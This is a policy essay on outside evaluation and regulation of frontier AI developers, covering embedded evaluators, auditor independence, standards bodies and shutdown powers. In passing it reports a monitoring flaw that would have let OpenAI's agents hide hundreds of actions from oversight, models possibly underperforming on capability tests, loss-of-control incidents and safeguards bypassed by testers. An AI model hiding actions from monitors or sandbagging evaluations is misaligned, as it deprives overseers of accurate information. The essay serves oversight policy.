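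METR did something close to an audit in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that a model might secretly sabotage its developer's work. The evidence METR lists includes test results, experiments on models that Anthropic deliberately gave bad tendencies, and observations of released models. Anthropic chose most of this evidence to support its own claims. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

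Audits can also come too late. If an auditor visits once a year and a breach is equally likely on any day, the breach will on average be six months old when the auditor arrives. In that time a developer could overtake a rival that had been a few months ahead.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

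Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

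Redactions can still cover a lot, as they did in METR's October study of Anthropic's research. METR could disclose this, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the top two levels can publish without approval, though those at the middle level see less. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

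Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

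METR avoids this conflict. It is funded by donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. But it has accepted computing credits from them, and it needs their permission for access. A developer that disliked METR's findings could refuse it access in future.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

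In a small first pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With access to internal code, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Someone testing only the finished model would probably have missed it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

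OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for a larger programme on 16 November. Two of them published their terms separately, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
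| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; public results on released models only |

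This is clearly less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff write to each other (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

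Apollo and Transluce can each publish only some of what they learn about OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Its uncensored findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which can stop a release. But Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones outsiders know least about.

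Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and can give every assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but its description matches the assessors' own. Some screening is reasonable, since an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. A fairer arrangement would let OpenAI object to an assessor on stated grounds but leave the decision to someone else. Common terms would also help, and the AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for them, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find, as Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains.

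Good terms are of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports both accounts. Whichever is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals have a reason to say less to an assessor.

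### Regulatory markets

Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw anything they have granted their evaluators. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is also voluntary. A law could make assessment compulsory, though officials might lack the expertise to carry out the assessments.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). It divides the work between government and private regulators:

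1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators obtain licences by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them.
4. The government measures the results, and can discipline a regulator that falls short or take away its licence.

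Private regulators can pay competitive salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Because they compete for clients, they also have a reason to find cheaper ways of achieving the same outcome. Private regulation works best when failures are common enough to count. A government could compare accident rates for self-driving cars after a few months, for example.

Catastrophes are much harder to use as a measure. Suppose a careless regulator lets its clients run a 1% risk of disaster each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the government would probably see the same clean record as from a careful regulator. The government would have to count near misses instead, or plant known faults and see which regulators found them.

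### What California and Illinois require

California has adopted part of this idea. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which are state-recognised private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. In a September 2026 executive order, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both newly signed laws, Random Length News reports.

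These laws help create a supply of trustworthy assessors. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would also create demand for them by requiring companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards, as the government does in a regulatory market. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations.

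To encourage developers to seek certification, an early draft of SB 813 would have given them a defence against some injury lawsuits if a recognised body had certified their model. This would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

Illinois has gone further in making checks compulsory. According to Tam, SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. This is more like a financial audit than a regulatory market, because the auditor checks whether a developer has followed existing rules. In a regulatory market, private regulators would also compete to design better rules. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, which is a long time given how fast AI was improving in 2026.

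A lawsuit can open a company's records sooner. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, which a voluntary evaluator cannot do, but such a case usually begins after something has gone wrong.

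### Assessors who depend on the companies they assess

In a regulatory market, as in most private auditing, the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. An inspector that finds too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Enron, an American energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in outside partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Andersen's reputation was worth far more than one client, but the partners who handled Enron had a lot to lose by upsetting the company. Faculty's position at Anthropic raises a similar concern, because a harsh report could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk.

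Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict on a larger scale. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and since the 1970s they have mostly charged the institutions that sell the debt instead of the investors who buy it. Before 2008, a bank with a package of mortgages to sell could approach several agencies and hire whichever offered the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

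In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute made Scale AI the first private evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI companies, and developers could choose whether to share their test results with the government, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, which gave one AI developer a large stake in a company authorised to test its competitors' models.

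### Remedies for the conflict

The best evidence on remedies comes from an experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there hired their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that someone would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

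The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Frontier AI also has no measure as simple as a smokestack reading. Random assignment needs a good supply of qualified assessors, but Anthropic and OpenAI both currently rely on METR. It may also face political resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and sellers of debt still choose who rates it.

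Pooled fees would be easier to introduce. A 0.1 per cent levy on the purchases and leases that Anthropic alone had due within twelve months would raise about $70 million, roughly four times METR's 2024 grant. The levy would remove assessors' financial dependence on individual developers, but developers could still pick lenient assessors if the choice remained theirs.

Public funding also means that the assessor does not depend on the developer for income. The UK AI Security Institute is already funded this way, but ministers can cut the budget or press for lenient findings. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot choose its inspectors or make them leave.

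Liability gives assessors a different motive to report accurately, because they have to pay for false reports. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay nearly $1.4 billion to settle claims over its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, but the settlement came about seven years too late to protect investors. A small nonprofit could pay almost none of the damages from a catastrophe, and the threat of liability might lead it to refuse to assess the riskiest models. Liability for deliberate falsehoods is easier to justify, because an honest assessor could avoid it.

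Under rotation, an assessor must leave after a fixed period, before it grows too close to the client. Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required the lead partner on a company's audit to change every five years, and the EU generally requires a new firm after ten. In AI, frequent rotation would waste scarce expertise because newcomers need time to learn a developer's systems. OpenAI's pilots already have this disadvantage because they last weeks or months, and OpenAI still decides which assessors return.

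The strongest remedy seems to be pooling developers' fees and having an outside body assign the assessors, since a developer would then control neither the money nor the choice of assessor. The law would also have to guarantee assessors access, because a developer could otherwise still punish an assessor by showing it less.

### How much four audits add

Suppose a developer has secretly broken a limit on training, and one audit has a 0.3 chance of finding the breach. If four audits are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.76. Racing gained a developer two points in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so the smallest penalty that would deter it falls from about 6.7 points (2/0.3) with one audit to about 2.6 points (2/0.76) with four.

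This calculation fails if the auditors share a method. Suppose all four rely on the same usage logs, and a breach leaves a trace there only 40% of the time. If it does, each auditor independently spots the trace with probability 0.75. One auditor still detects the breach with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, but the probability that at least one of the four detects it is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25⁴), or just under 0.4. Adding more auditors who use the same logs cannot raise it above 0.4.

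The rating agencies had this problem as well as the conflict of interest over pay. Their models shared the assumption that house prices would not fall sharply across the whole United States at once, so a second top rating gave investors little extra protection. AI evaluators could repeat the mistake if they all used the same AI model to read their evidence. The Hugging Face investigators already had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

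More audits also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent auditors wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time, the developer faces at least one false accusation about 19% of the time. Whoever acts on a finding against a developer will therefore need a way to confirm it first.

OpenAI's four assessors use different methods, which makes them less likely to all fail for the same reason. But they also investigate different questions, so they do not provide four chances to find the same breach. Zvi points out that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could miss a broken promise to slow down, even if each did its own work perfectly.

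## Setting common standards and stopping unsafe systems

An evaluator may find that a model is very good at breaking into computers, but this achieves little unless someone has set a limit on that ability and can hold the model back. In the summer of 2026, several influential people wanted to give both jobs to a self-regulatory organisation based on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

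### How FINRA governs brokers

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but brokers must obey it because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent connection with one.

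Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* presents this as an advantage for AI, because a body with its own income could hire evaluators and build test equipment without waiting for Congress to approve the money each year.

FINRA drafts its own rules and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. Minor changes can take effect at once. Significant changes need the SEC's approval, which follows a public comment period and can take up to 240 days. The SEC can also delete or rewrite FINRA's rules.

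FINRA's examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony. A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing and can then appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failures that included misleading its customers. FINRA can expel a firm for the worst violations, and the firm then has to stop dealing with the public.

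These powers help only within FINRA's jurisdiction. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran mainly through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. The SEC, which oversaw that business, also missed the fraud.

### What a voluntary body cannot copy

AI developers could reproduce much of this by contract. They could found a nonprofit, give outsiders most of the seats on its board, pay it fees, admit its inspectors and even agree to fines. But they could not force anyone to join or stay, and a developer that the nonprofit expelled could keep selling its models.

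The largest penalty a voluntary body can impose on a member is therefore roughly what the member would lose by leaving. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if inspectors catch half of all racing, the threat of expulsion deters a developer only if membership is worth at least four points to it. A respected safety certificate might be worth that much if large customers insisted on one. Thomas suggests that the federal government could help by buying AI only from developers that comply.

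The other powers that a voluntary body lacks also come from statute. FINRA's rules have the force of law even for firms that opposed them, and the SEC can step in if the rules are too weak. Thomas concludes that Congress would have to pass a law to make an AI body's rules binding, require developers to join, create an antitrust exception for safety work, and turn CAISI, the government's testing centre, into a full supervising agency.

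After a large blackout in 1965, the American electricity industry founded a reliability council, whose standards were voluntary for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005. A voluntary body can thus come to set compulsory standards, but in this case Congress acted only after a disaster.

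Even a statute might not give a private AI body the power to block a model's release. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), published by the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business advocacy group, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Courts have not gone that far, but they do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that blocked a release on its own authority could face the same objection, so the final order to stop a model may have to come from the government.

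### Demis Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

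Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests) and set a threshold score for each. Any organisation with a model that reached those scores would count as a "Frontier Lab", wherever it was based and whether or not it let the public download the model. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

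At first, frontier developers would voluntarily submit each model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. It could also look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first, and drop any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

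Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Thomas reports that Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

Starting with voluntary tests is sensible, because a compulsory test that doesn't work would block safe models or approve dangerous ones. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before release. A review before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Thomas would close this gap by requiring models to pass safety tests before internal use as well.

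The power to coordinate a slowdown is the vaguest part of the plan. Hassabis does not explain who would order one, what would trigger it, or what would happen to a developer that refused. While membership remained voluntary, the body could only ask developers to slow down, and those that agreed would face the antitrust problem.

Hassabis would use benchmarks to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Benchmarks measure capability, which is what matters, but a developer learns a model's scores only after training it, and might be able to make the model underperform. Thomas would instead start by covering any model that takes at least 10²⁶ operations to train, a total the developer can work out before training starts. Reaching it in three months would take roughly 32,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. However, better methods could produce a dangerous model with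 fewer operations, so Thomas wants a test of capability to replace this threshold later.

### Keeping members from capturing the board

Developers would know far more about their models than most public governors, which makes regulatory capture a serious danger. They could use their influence to keep the rules weak, or to support strict rules that suited them, such as a test that only a company with a large security department could pass. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, agreed in September that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting" (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

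A majority of public governors gives the public only limited protection. If all 22 of FINRA's governors vote, a motion needs 12 votes to pass, so the 10 industry governors, voting together, need to persuade only two of the 12 public governors. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) also warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board gradually stops putting the public first.

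Thomas proposes several defences. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own. A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The government supervisor would decide which developers the rules covered, because existing members could otherwise set the scope to suit themselves. If the body failed to write a rule that the supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could write it.

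Requiring support from both groups should produce governors whom developers respect, but it also lets developers reject their toughest critics. Five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate by withholding their support.

To weaken developers' financial influence, Thomas would raise the money from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would work better if suppliers and frontier developers were separate, but Google is both, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic.

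Political control is the opposite danger. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new agency would follow the politics of whoever held office. He thinks a private board would be better protected if only the board itself could remove its members. This is a good argument for a private body, but the choice of the first members would then be very important, because nobody outside the board could easily correct a bad one.

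### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a regulator much like the one Hassabis wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Technology leaders had complained about the government's improvised interventions that summer, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily disable its Fable 5 model.

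On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

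The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to unnamed sources cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently verified this account.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports about the authority do not describe any power to enforce these standards. As of 4 December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched it.

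Without a supervisor, nobody outside the industry could order the authority to strengthen a weak rule. Certifying auditors would also give developers influence over their own inspectors. The authority could still be useful. If developers reported incidents in the same format, an evaluator could compare incidents across companies, and a legislature could later make tested standards compulsory.

Its membership may be a harder problem, because a voluntary authority would have no power over a developer that did not join. Meta and xAI were not among the three founders. According to Lawfare, xAI was also the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body.

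### Other ways to divide the powers

Some proposals would give government a much larger role, while one agreement already in effect gives it almost none. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on its June framework. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the bill.

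On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. On 18 November Governor Newsom recommended new California state laws.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a system | On what threshold | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market | Failing the body's assessment | Review lasts up to 30 days before release |
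| Amodei's aviation-style regulator | The government | A government agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | The government | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | No time limit proposed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress; each developer also writes a safety plan | The developer, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours; then the court decides |
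| California's recommendations | The state | Licensed independent verification organisations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Immediately, with court review afterwards |
| White House Accord | Each company, with joint work on best practices | An internal team and an outside auditor | Only the company | None | No timetable for stopping a model |

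Amodei's most important idea is that developers should have to pass safety tests before releasing a model. The principle comes from aviation, but aviation's timetable would not work for AI, because the FAA takes years to certify a new airliner and developers release new models every few months.

The FAA's record also shows that a public regulator can depend too heavily on the industry it oversees. The FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei wants legal protection against political favouritism in the regulator's decisions, but his proposal needs equally strong protection against the regulator relying on developers' staff.

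Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower than Amodei's essay. He lists four areas for testing: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the bill, automated research alone could not justify stopping a model, although it is the main reason he gives for slowing down.

The bill's threshold is also very high. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Commerce Department could act before such harm occurred, but it would have to convince a judge that the harm was foreseeable and near. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

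The argument for involving a judge is reasonable. After that summer's improvised restrictions, developers had cause to fear that officials might stop a model for political reasons. But the bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, removing protections in states that wanted to go further.

California's proposals would give officials the strongest powers of the four. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verification organisations would continuously assess developers and give state regulators unredacted findings. An emergency order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed.

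The state could also act before an emergency. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that it could limit recursive self-improvement by capping how much computing power a company lets AI systems use for AI research. Of the four designs, only this one includes an explicit power to set the pace of AI development. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power their AI systems used for AI research and show that they could shut their models down. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

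None of this was law in early December. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to it than Congress is.

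The White House Accord leaves every decision with the companies. Each signatory promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document creates no penalties and appoints no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also does not define what an auditor must test. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding".

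On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Accord may be partly enforceable. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", in wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

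A shutdown order also works only if someone controls every copy of the model. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall one that the public has downloaded. Thomas proposes a public register of downloadable models and would let American businesses offer only those listed. This would restrain most companies but not a determined individual with enough computing power, so regulators would have to test such models before release.

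### Five problems for a standards body

Nguyen and colleagues support founding a standards body but name five problems that could ruin it: independence, national security secrets, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Independence is weakest in the Standards Authority and the Accord. Developers would found the authority without an outside supervisor, and under the Accord each company picks its own auditor. Anthropic's bill would make evaluators register with the government, but registration alone does not stop a developer from looking for a lenient one. California handles this best because the state could assign evaluators to developers and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

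There are also reasons for secrecy. A test can reveal how to carry out a new kind of attack, and a body with access to every unreleased frontier model would attract foreign spies. Hassabis's plan to use the national laboratories would help, since they already handle classified work. The SEC is not set up for secret testing, which is a weakness of the Bessent plan. California's demand for unredacted findings would give the state another store of dangerous information to protect. The Accord lets companies keep most of their secrets, but the public learns very little.

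Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing findings into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these categories set before the first test, because officials tend to classify more and more without a limit. California could adopt the same system and still receive the findings it needs.

Legitimacy depends on who has a say. In this respect, laws passed by Congress or a state legislature are more legitimate than rules written by three companies. But foreign governments may not accept an American body as a judge of international standards, especially if American companies pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, and protect funding for testing on matters such as privacy. Hassabis offers seats to technical experts and open-source developers, who represent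 a much smaller part of the public. Thomas would bar foreign developers from voting or sitting on the board, partly because their staff could not obtain security clearances.

Guaranteed access requires either a law or a contract that a developer cannot easily leave. California's plan, Amodei's regulator and Anthropic's bill would all make testing compulsory. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, developers could withdraw their models at any time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying access to funding in multi-year agreements that cover internal models. The Standards Authority could adopt such agreements without waiting for Congress.

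The need to hire AI experts is an argument for private bodies over government regulators. Thomas estimates that a top AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million a year. He argues that Congress could in theory let a government regulator pay such salaries, but in practice never does. The regulator Amodei proposes could hire private evaluators instead, and California plans to rely on them. But none of the plans would increase the number of experts, and several new bodies would compete for the same few people.

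All of these designs leave the problem of measurement largely unsolved. Secret tests that change every three months would make cheating harder, but they do not show how a test score relates to harm in the real world. Anthropic's bill depends on knowing this, because a court has to judge whether a model could cause $1 billion in damage. Certifying a model once is also unreliable when its developer keeps changing it. California's continuous assessments are closer to certifying a developer's procedures and monitoring instead of a single version of a model, as recommended by Nguyen and colleagues. They also want the body to state openly that confidence in its early results is provisional.

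Their main structural proposal is to separate three functions that Hassabis would give to one body:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for this work.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Developers would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks.
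- Evaluation means testing the models. Institutions with a record of public service would coordinate it, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

This would correct the worst fault of the Standards Authority, because its founders could pay for test equipment without defining safety for themselves. California's plan partly fits the scheme. The state would write the standards, but evaluators would turn them into test procedures, and a verification organisation might choose procedures that its clients can easily pass.

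Separating the three functions has drawbacks. If the three organisations disagree about a new danger, testing could stall while developers keep releasing models. It is also unclear who would provide enough neutral funding. None of the three functions includes the power to stop a model, so the scheme would work best under a regulator that has that power and can settle disagreements.

### A failed test ten days before release

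Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March, evaluators have it attempt 100 simulated break-ins, and it succeeds in 26, above the limit of 20. The developer disputes the result, saying that the high score was bad luck and that the evaluators switched off safeguards that the public version will have.

More testing can show whether the model's 26% success rate was luck. If its true rate were exactly 20% and the attempts were independent, it would still succeed at least 26 times in 100 attempts about 9% of the time. It would succeed at least 104 times in 400 attempts, which is also 26%, only about 0.2% of the time. The evaluators could probably run the 400 attempts within the ten days.

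Someone has to decide whether the model must pass the test with or without its safeguards, because repeating the test cannot settle that question. The safeguards would stop many attackers, but others would find a way round them, as British government experts did with GPT-5.5 in six hours.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, the body can ask for a delay, but the developer can release the model on 20 March anyway. Once passing becomes compulsory, the model stays off the American market while the dispute continues. Hassabis does not describe an appeal. In Thomas's version, the developer would first try to settle with the body's enforcement staff, and could then appeal to its board, the supervisor and a federal court. That could take months, so most developers would probably fix the model or add safeguards instead.

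Under Anthropic's bill, the evaluator must first decide whether it has found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. If so, it must tell the Commerce Department by 13 March. The department then has a week to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but 26 successful simulated break-ins do not prove harm on that scale. If the judge has not acted by 20 March, the developer can release the model.

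In California, an evaluator with continuous access might have noticed the problem weeks earlier. If not, it would send its full findings to the state. Officials could order a halt on, say, 12 March, and the developer would have to obey the order while challenging it in court. But a disputed test result six successes over the limit may not be compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Officials would also have to try the least restrictive measure, and might let the developer release the model without its hacking abilities. If the evidence did not show an emergency, the outcome would depend on whether the legislature had made passing the test a condition of release.

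In each case, it matters a great deal what happens if nobody has settled the dispute by 20 March. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the developer $200 million, while releasing a model that was too dangerous would cause $10 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is more than 2%. But the developer would pay for the delay, while other people would bear most of the damage, so it has too little reason to wait. An automatic hold after a failed test would correct this, provided evaluators had a firm deadline for the retest and could not keep a safe model off the market indefinitely.

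## Coordinating between governments

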